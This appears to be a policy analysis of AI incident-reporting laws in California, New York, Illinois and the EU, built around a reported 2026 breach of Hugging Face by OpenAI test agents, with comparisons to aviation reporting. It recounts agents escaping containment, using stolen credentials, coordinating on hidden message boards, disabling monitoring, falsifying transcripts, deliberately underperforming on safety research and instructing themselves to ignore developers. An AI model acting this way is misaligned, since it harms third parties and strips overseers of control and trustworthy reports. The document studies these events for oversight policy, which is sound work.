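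California's legislature deliberately narrowed the definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The whistleblower part of SB 53 still has a broader definition, which includes thefts of model weights that result in property damage.

Only the fourth category clearly covers near misses, and its conditions are demanding. The model must deceive the developer, so a model that openly broke out of a test environment would not qualify, and neither would one that lied only to a customer. This narrow definition helps explain why LawAI doubted that OpenAI had to report the July breach.

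OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research is a harder case. Staff first saw the behaviour in ordinary work, the model's responses didn't disclose it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. But OpenAI could argue that poor work doesn't subvert its controls, or that the behaviour didn't demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI published the finding anyway, but another company might have taken either argument as a reason to say nothing.

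It is reasonable to exclude tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, because evaluators may run thousands of them and reporting every failure would overwhelm the state. But the exclusion also covers tests whose results alarm the people who ran them. Merken and Scarcella describe the same gap in American law generally: a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there was no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers. A narrower exclusion could exempt expected failures but still require a report when a test shows an ability or a form of deception that the company had ruled out.

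The European definition of a serious incident is much broader. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company. But like the state laws, it doesn't generally treat a worrying test result as an incident.

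### When the clock starts

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the company decides when it starts. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, which can start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

Suppose engineers find strong evidence in logs on 1 June that a model has tampered with its monitoring, and the company's lawyers conclude on 20 June that this was a critical safety incident. The New York report would be due on 4 June. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 June, which would give it until 5 July to report. The state might reply that discovering the facts is enough, but the statute doesn't define "discovering".

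All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This report goes to whichever authority can respond, such as the police.

The European code bases its reporting deadlines on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A shorter deadline for disruptions than for deaths is reasonable because other victims may still be able to protect themselves while a disruption continues.

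### Models that never reach the market

Article 55 applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market. The AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under its preamble, a company that uses its own model purely for internal processes has not placed it on the market, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

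The rules still cover some work before release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so a model that a company intends to sell is covered while still in development. The gap is models that the company never intends to sell. A research model that only designs experiments would probably fall outside the rules. If it also wrote the training data for a commercial product, regulators could argue that its work was essential to that product, but the company could reasonably dispute this.

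The American laws don't have this gap because they apply to anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model, and they cover risks from the developer's own use of it. Large developers must summarize their assessments of those risks for the state, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's office must agree to it.

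Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a test and destroys a medical supplier's records, costing $40 million but injuring nobody. The damage would probably be serious enough for a report in Europe, but the model isn't on the market. California's law covers the model, but the damage is far below its $1 billion threshold. Unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes, the company could lawfully leave the incident out of its reports in both places. The supplier might not know what had destroyed its records.

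### How the laws treat open weights

None of the state laws exempts open-weight models. They define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes weights must produce the same report as one that sells access. The EU exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk.

The incident rules suit open models less well than closed ones. The category for unauthorised access to weights hardly applies when anyone may download them. A developer must report other incidents that it discovers, but it may never learn what other people do with the copies they download.

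The rules mostly don't cover people who download a model and modify it. Fine-tuning a downloaded model takes very little computing power, so a person who does it probably isn't a "frontier developer" under the state laws. As a guide, the European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Removing a model's safeguards can take as few as ten training examples, so someone could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the threshold.

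### Who reads the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it. SB 53 doesn't give the office its own power to inspect a company or demand further records, and only the attorney general can sue for the fines. New York's new office has more authority. It can make rules, consider requiring more information after an incident, and charge large developers for its running costs. Those developers must also register with it or pay $1,000 a day until they do.

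The public will learn little from the incident reports. CalMatters (2025) reports that people can't obtain them through California's public records law, and that officials may redact even the versions that go to the governor and legislators. The state will publish anonymous, combined figures once a year. The first are due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), with New York's due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Because so few companies are large frontier developers, California may struggle to include useful details without revealing which company they concern.

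All three states let companies redact their published documents without first getting an official's approval. In Illinois, an outside auditor will be able to see the unredacted versions of the documents a company publishes under the act. The company can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other.

The Illinois audits have three limits. The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and the publication rules, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass. The bill's text also doesn't directly extend the audit to the separate section on incident reports, so an auditor might never check whether the company reported every incident it should have. Finally, the company must publish the audit report but can redact it, and officials who ask for the report may get a copy with the same kinds of redactions, so the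 auditor may know more about the company than the state does.

None of the three state laws gives an official the power to stop a dangerous model. ARI argues that a federal law based on SB 53 would need to add emergency powers, since a report of an imminent catastrophe is of little use to an agency that can't act on it. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't retrieve weights that have already been downloaded.

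### Protection for staff

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, from retaliation for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

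An engineer who works on products and sees a dangerous test result isn't a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but perhaps not for reporting a danger that broke no law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. Under the act, a company couldn't use an agreement like OpenAI's to stop safety staff from going to the attorney general, but the staff wouldn't necessarily be free to criticise the company in public.

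Illinois has similar protections. New York's RAISE Act has none, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts did. New York's general labour law may partly make up for the omission, because it already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, including, in some circumstances, those who go public.

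### Older laws that also apply

AI companies also have to follow disclosure laws that protect investors and consumers. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States first files a registration document called an S-1. If the S-1 contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact it needed to include, investors can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 2026 shows how securities law can bring out safety information. The company disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies even if the company expects the acceleration but hasn't yet observed it. This put a judgement about safety policy into a document that carries heavy legal liability, as blog posts seldom do. It isn't clear that securities law prompted the disclosure, since METR had published its own doubts about the threshold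 five days earlier.

Under securities law, information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A danger to third parties is material if it could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or lost sales, but an investor may care little about harm the company will never have to pay for. In this respect, investors resemble the customers in the economic models.

A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information. If a developer's AI agent broke into another company, the victim might have to file under this rule while the developer might not, unless the break-in also compromised the developer's systems. The developer might still need to mention serious legal or financial consequences in its regular filings.

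Breach-notification laws have a similar limit. As Merken and Scarcella explain, all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. An agent that steals passwords or medical records could trigger these laws, but one that copies source code or shuts down a server might not. The duty to notify usually falls on the organisation that held the data, which may not know whose agent was responsible.

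Laws against deception apply more widely, but they punish a company for misleading people about its safeguards and generally don't require it to report what it finds. The Federal Trade Commission has less basis for a case against a company that makes no safety claims than against one that makes many, which gives companies a reason to say less about safety. Merken and Scarcella add that the Justice Department could try to use fraud or computer-crime laws against a developer that knowingly or recklessly let its system commit a crime.

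### Enforcement so far

In the first public test of SB 53, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to assess each new model for four dangers, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

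OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. That answer might be adequate for cybersecurity, which the older policy covers, but it is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says is not assessed under that policy. Even if a court found three violations, the fines could not exceed $3 million.

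The case shows how SB 53 can help outsiders. The Midas Project compared two sets of documents that OpenAI had published, so it needed no inside information. But the comparison was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific promise, which gives other companies one more reason to make vague promises.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has relied on broader powers. In August he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can reach internal records that no disclosure law requires a company to publish. In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate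 safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance and deception are much older grounds for a lawsuit than SB 53, and no court appears to have imposed a fine under SB 53.

In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before its own models broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, but a company already under investigation also gains from rules that bind its rivals equally.

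### Federal bills on incident reporting

No federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour they discover in their systems. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require them to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would cover many of the near misses that the state definitions leave out. The FRONTIER Act would also create a federal channel for reporting critical safety incidents.

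The states have planned for a federal system. California can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if the reports go only to the federal government. New York would accept the same arrangement but require companies to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. Under the Illinois bill, the state would accept a federal rule only if it included independent audits at least equivalent to the state's own.

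## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what was reported, when and to whom

Congress had passed none of these bills by July 2026, when OpenAI models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI therefore had wide discretion over what to disclose, to whom and when. It told Hugging Face on the day it connected its models with the breach, and told the public the next day. But its staff had seen warning signs eight weeks earlier, and the public did not learn of them until August.

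### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, says that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging notes with other agents on an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the leaders who handled a later incident, on 5 July, were unaware of the message board and its significance. It doesn't explain why the news hadn't reached them.

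On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI's own responders had therefore identified the message board eight days before 5 July, which makes the company's explanation about that date more puzzling.

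By 5 July the agents' activity had disabled an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and opened a security incident. The next day OpenAI reported a flaw in the service to JFrog, which makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had regained internet access.

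The table follows OpenAI's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did | Who else found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| 5–7 July | Responders find the compromised service, repair it and resume testing | JFrog, about the flaw in its software |
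| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI doesn't notice | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI learns of the intrusion and asks whether its own data is safe | The public, from Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents' part in the breach | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | The public |
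| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at Black Hat, a security conference | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full chronology, including the warning signs | The public |

### From Hugging Face's notice to OpenAI's admission

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert pointed OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's own network, and they began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation, and said it had also found the name of an OpenAI server during that investigation.

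The two sides of the later lawsuit disagree about who discovered what. In its admission of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI as claiming that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Neither version fits the chronology very well. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, but the alert was about what the agents were doing inside OpenAI. Connecting that activity to the intrusion took evidence from both companies.

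OpenAI made the admission quickly and labelled its findings preliminary. Its statement described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the June alert or the compromise that responders had found on 5 July. Its writers may not have known about the earlier signs, but readers that day would probably have thought that the agents had escaped without warning.

On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials during the breach to enter four accounts on four other services, and that they had entered a few more accounts during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. It also clarified that the more capable of the two models, which its first statement had called "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never planned to release, a distinction that matters under European law.

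### The reports of 26 August and the limits on the outside review

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the same day that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). The most damaging disclosures were in OpenAI's own report, which described the late-May observation and the decision of 27 June. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concluded from these that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also revealed that in May, during unrelated training, agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials to upload material to the platform.

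OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but it said little about why they hadn't. The report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company said it was separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), was disappointed and complained of a lack of self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture.

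The outside review couldn't fill that gap, because it examined the models and not the company. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI defined the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded three things:

- the earlier incidents in training, including those of May;
- the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure;
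- OpenAI's investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat.

The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. So they could explain in detail why an agent joined the attack, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue. No independent party has yet published a check of OpenAI's statements about what its employees knew before the breach. Those statements are mostly unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe them but not to think they are complete.

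OpenAI also limited the evidence the reviewers could share. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them quote only thirty in the public version, and they had to paraphrase the rest. About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, so the reviewers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

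Some of this reflects well on OpenAI. The reviewers were originally due to spend two days on its premises. The company invited them back twice, and on the last visit it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier ones.

Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but even honest reviewers have to think about the next invitation if they depend on one. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The interviews would be the most useful of these for working out what a company knew.

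### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

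According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. If so, they probably knew when the company published its long account of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. OpenAI may have thought the wiki incident too minor to announce, since filling an abandoned wiki with notes does far less harm than breaking into a company. But both incidents involved the same basic failure, agents communicating through outside systems without permission. The wiki incident became public only because outsiders pieced together deleted pages from the site's edit history.

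### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI responded on 16 September by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a set of rules it promised to follow, together with six reports of bad behaviour by its models. "Misalignment" here means that a model acts against its instructions or its developer's intentions. The framework covers many near misses that the state laws don't, because it applies whether or not anyone was hurt.

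Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed limit |

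OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and may delay details for legal or security reasons or to give others time to fix a flaw. The company says it will favor publishing when it is unsure how significant a case is. It has no precise test for what qualifies, and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. An employee whose case the reviewers reject can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

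The first six reports cover a broad range of behaviour. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 examples. In another, models in training tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data. In a third, a model looked for other people's exposed credentials and made up a company's earnings when it couldn't get the figures. Two described models that uploaded files to public websites without permission. The sixth described agents exchanging answers on a message board inside OpenAI, the behaviour that led to the July breach.

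The earliest of these events took place in October 2025, yet OpenAI says it observed all six in the last six months. If both dates are right, the company took more than four months to notice the October case. The framework's deadlines can't shorten such a delay, since they apply only after someone has noticed the problem.

If the framework had existed in May and a member of the internal team had flagged the message board on the 26th, OpenAI would have published a report on the twelve-day track by about 11 June, a month before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Even if nobody outside had reacted, the review would have given the facts to the safety and alignment teams. But a breach of another company's systems would generally go on the slow track, so the deadline is least certain in the cases that outsiders most need to know about.

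Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that the company had acted voluntarily because the industry had no common standard. That is fair, and OpenAI's rules require more than the law does. But the company can change or abandon them, and it judges its own compliance.

### California's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November. KQED notes that OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company was tied to an earlier agreement with him. His office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models. It says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, which is consistent with OpenAI's dating of the compromise to 11–13 July and with Wijk and colleagues' estimate of about 700 agents.

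In the allegation that attracted most attention, the state says OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment.

The public had heard about far fewer cases by name. The Hugging Face breach, the wiki and the six reports of September make eight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions a ninth from October, when OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The difference between nine and 80 is not a count of hidden cases, because some of the September cases involved no escape and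 OpenAI had mentioned other cases in passing, such as the accounts its models entered during other tests. The state and the company may also count differently, since a single test can involve hundreds of agents.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to Smalley, the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarises the charge as stonewalling. If the state is right on both points, OpenAI gave the total but withheld the records that would show what each incident was. A company may have lawful reasons to redact documents or contest a subpoena, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI had them.

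The state brings its deception claim under the Unfair Competition Law. On its public-nuisance claim, the California Department of Justice says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The complaint's title page cites the statutes behind both claims but not SB 53.

Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the practices, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though the state could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. Even so, an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

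OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical report, the independent review, the notices it had sent to affected organisations and the new framework, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its models, which gives OpenAI's first point some support, but that point doesn't answer the allegation about withheld records.

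### Whether the law required a report

The models carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, two of the behaviours that California's SB 53 associates with catastrophe. But nobody was killed or injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so the breach probably falls outside the first three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident.

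The fourth category, deception of the developer, is more promising for the state. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company's monitoring. It could also say that this happened during a test, but the exclusion for tests may not apply because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. The state would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's own description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world would help.

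A report would then have been due 15 days after OpenAI discovered the incident, or 4 August if counted from 20 July. If discovery means finding out about the falsified transcripts, the deadline would probably have been later. Either way, the confidential report under California's law would have been due two weeks or more after OpenAI made the incident public.

In Europe, the answer depends on the model. The research prototype caused most of the damage, but OpenAI never meant to sell it, so the rules probably don't cover it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI, agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. That could well be a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The five-day deadline would have been 25 July, counted from 20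 July, when OpenAI connected its models with the breach.

Both deadlines came after the public admission, so the more useful question is whether either law would have forced out the earlier signs.

| Event | California: qualifies? | California: due | EU: qualifies? | EU: due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: message board and internet access | Very unlikely | 10 June | Very unlikely | 31 May |
| 27 June: alert about the test | Unlikely | 12 July | Unlikely | 2 July |
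| 5 July: compromise of an internal service | Arguable | 20 July | Arguable, if a released model took part | 10 July |
| 20 July: link to Hugging Face | Arguable | 4 August | Probable, for GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July |

The dates are the reporting deadlines each law would have set if the event had qualified and the reporting period had started that day. The EU column uses the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. Only the compromise of 5 July had much chance of triggering a report before OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. On the strictest reading, the European AI Office would have received that report on 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. To prevent the break-in, an official would have had to read the report, understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop testing within hours. The report would not have gone to Hugging Face, because both systems require the developer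 to inform officials.

The wiki would have been even easier to leave out. It injured nobody, and The Next Web notes that it fits neither of the code's main categories, which are security breaches and serious harm.

California has another route to enforcement, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the safety framework it published in May. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a procedure for critical safety incidents, with steps for detection and triage, investigation and external reporting. If the procedure required staff to pass on signs like those of late May and they didn't, the state could allege a violation even though the events themselves were not reportable.

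### Concealment or failure to notice

The evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI failed to notice the breach itself, rather than concealed it. If OpenAI had known that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it would hardly have written to ask whether its own data was safe. It stopped the test within hours of the July alert and admitted responsibility the day after it found the link. It also resumed testing on 7 July, which would have been extremely reckless if its leaders had understood what had been happening since May.

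"Failure to notice" understates the fault of the company as a whole, though, because one team noticed in May and other staff noticed in June. Nobody with the authority to stop the work combined what they knew, and the people who looked at the June alert misjudged it. This is less sinister than concealment, but the result for Hugging Face was the same. A duty to report what a company "knows" may therefore accomplish little, since OpenAI's employees had the information for weeks before its leaders, by the company's account, had any idea there was something to report.

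OpenAI's prompt admission in July is also weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because staying quiet would have been risky. By 20 July Hugging Face had OpenAI's server name in its own records and, as the victim, had good reason to make it public. With the wiki, discovery must have seemed unlikely, and OpenAI said nothing until outsiders published. The economic models predict this pattern for a company that weighs the chance of being caught. Two cases can't establish that OpenAI reasons this way, and it might equally have treated them differently because one was more serious. Still, if Reuters is right about what the leaders knew, the wiki is the clearest case in this affair of OpenAI deliberately staying silent.

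The state's allegation about subpoenas could change the assessment. Internal messages from late May and June would show whether anyone warned of a problem and who decided to continue. If those messages contain nothing damaging, OpenAI has a strong incentive to produce them.

### What candour cost OpenAI

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It also delayed other major training runs and tightened its controls, which it said meant slower research. It would have needed to do most of this even if it had kept the incident secret.

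The legal consequences are more closely tied to disclosure. Fifteen states formed a coalition to demand transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. (The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, which is wrong if it means a public release.) California then sued. Boone reports that Bonta is using OpenAI's own publications against it, citing the October report about agents disabling their monitoring and a later research paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack closely matches what the company disclosed on 26 August.

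OpenAI also benefited somewhat from its candour. Hugging Face had the best claim for damages, but on the day of the admission its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and he later said he wouldn't sue. OpenAI can also cite its publications in court, as its spokesperson already does in public. OpenAI would probably have fared worse if Hugging Face had named it first.

The late-May observation is different because Hugging Face could not have discovered it. OpenAI volunteered it, and it is among the facts most useful to a plaintiff trying to prove that the attack was foreseeable. A lawyer advising another developer might well recommend what OpenAI did with METR and Redwood, which was to let outsiders study the models in depth but exclude the company's own decisions from the review.

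## Incident and defect reporting in aviation, nuclear power, cars and medicines

After the July breach, OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could examine, and it excluded its own staff's decisions. After a fatal crash in the United States, an airline can't choose what investigators examine. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't punish anyone, can demand the airline's records and question its staff. Nuclear power, cars and medicines also have long-standing rules that make companies report safety problems. All four regimes have still missed serious dangers, sometimes because a company kept quiet and sometimes because officials didn't act on the reports they had.

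The table gives the main American rules.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Cars | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Aircraft operators | Plant operators | Manufacturers | Manufacturers |
| What triggers a report | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Emergencies, shutdowns and failures that could disable a safety system | Death and injury claims, complaints and warranty figures; any safety defect | Serious and unexpected harm to a patient, whatever the cause |
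| Deadline | Immediately | One to eight hours; written report within 60 days | Every quarter; five working days for a defect | 15 days |
| Who else can report | Pilots, controllers and other staff, in confidence | Plant staff, to inspectors on site | Drivers | Doctors and patients |
| Who checks | Accident investigators | Inspectors based at each plant | The regulator's defect investigators | Inspectors who examine company records |

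### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

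The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the programme received no reports in six months. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and the airline pilots' union told the agency that someone else had to receive the reports. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead.

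Pilots who report to the ASRS get limited immunity. Under the terms in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The pilot must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years and must not have shown a lack of competence. The FAA can still find that a violation took place, but a regulation that NASA (2016) quotes bars it from using the report as evidence, except for accidents and crimes.

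Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter for more detail. To protect confidentiality, NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. Some of the results were modest, such as Los Angeles airport agreeing to repaint and enlarge a taxiway marking that was hard to see in bad weather. Others affected the whole industry, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential crew activity during critical parts of a flight.

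NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented, and it states in its *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports. The system is good at discovering hazards, but it can't establish how common they are, and NASA can't order anyone to correct them.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress how much the authorities could have known beforehand.

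Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, or about 1.5 a month, through their airlines' confidential reporting programmes. Such programmes now cover 262 operators, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. Radar records show that helicopters on two local routes came within 500 feet of an airliner 5.6 times a month. The periods and definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pilots reported only a minority of very close encounters through their airlines' programmes.

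An automatic system counted encounters at greater distances, within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. FlightGlobal reports 15,214 of them from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 390 a month.

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so in this case it was responsible for much of the risk it was supposed to detect. Its automatic system produced 874 reports of possible danger around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them classified none as a near mid-air collision. They concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule and had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close.

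After a near miss in 2013, local controllers had proposed moving or closing part of the helicopter route. They later suggested labelling the danger areas as "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. The NTSB concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had not analysed the data well enough or acted in time.

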